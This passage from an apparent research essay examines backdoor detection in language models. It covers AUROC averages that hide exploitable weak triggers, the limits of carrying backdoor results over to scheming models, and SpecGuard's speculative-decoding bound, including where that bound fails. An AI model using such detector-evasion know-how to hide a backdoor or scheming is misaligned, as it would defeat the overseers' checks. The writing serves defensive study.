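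The experiments are easier than the game, where a detector can learn nothing from the input alone, in one respect. Their triggers contain something that no trusted input contains, such as a checkerboard, a tag or a Bob-like name, so a detector can succeed by recognising an unusual input, as it could with the name "Bob" in the original quirky test.

Average scores hide the weak cases that an attacker would look for. The functional attribution method's average of 0.93 on BackdoorBench includes a score of 0.765 for one attack on one data set, where a competing defence scored 0.999. An attacker who could choose among the 25 combinations would choose that one. Averages can also hide weak cases within a single model. A detector has an AUROC of 0.98 if it scores 98% of triggers above every normal input and the other 2% below every normal input. An attacker who knew which triggers were in that 2%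 could evade the detector every time.

The known attacks may also be unusually easy to detect. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored language models and found that simple methods of planting a backdoor often disturb the rest of the model. For example, many of their models became easier to manipulate with prompts unrelated to the trigger. They doubt that anyone would deploy such models. They also point out that ordinary models have many harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as replying in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", so a detector that flagged them all would produce many false alarms.

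Results on backdoored models also may not carry over to deceptive alignment. Researchers plant a backdoor by training the model on examples of the bad behaviour, as in Kaneko's experiments with poisoned data, but Erik notes that a scheming model would misbehave without ever having done so before. A detector that works because training left a separate mechanism for the trigger might find no comparable mechanism in such a model.

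With additional information, a defender can get a guarantee that covers more than known attacks. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses a technique that many services already run to speed up language models, in which a small draft model proposes the next few words and the main model accepts or rejects them. If the draft model doesn't have the backdoor, its proposals still resemble normal behaviour when a trigger changes the main model's behaviour, so the main model rejects more of them.

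Let m be the share of probability on which the draft model and the normally behaving main model disagree about the next word. Suppose a trigger works with probability s and, when it does, moves a share δ of the main model's probability to other words. Wen and colleagues prove that the expected acceptance rate then falls by at least

sδ − 2m

With δ at 0.9 and m at 0.2, a trigger that always works lowers the rate by at least 0.5. The attacker can make the fall smaller only by making the backdoor less reliable or its effect weaker. The proof doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, but it assumes that the main model behaves normally whenever the trigger fails. It also needs a clean and accurate draft model, since with m at 0.45 the guaranteed fall for the same trigger would be zero. The signal comes entirely from changes in the output, so if the main model gives its usual answer for a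 different reason, δ is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any fall.
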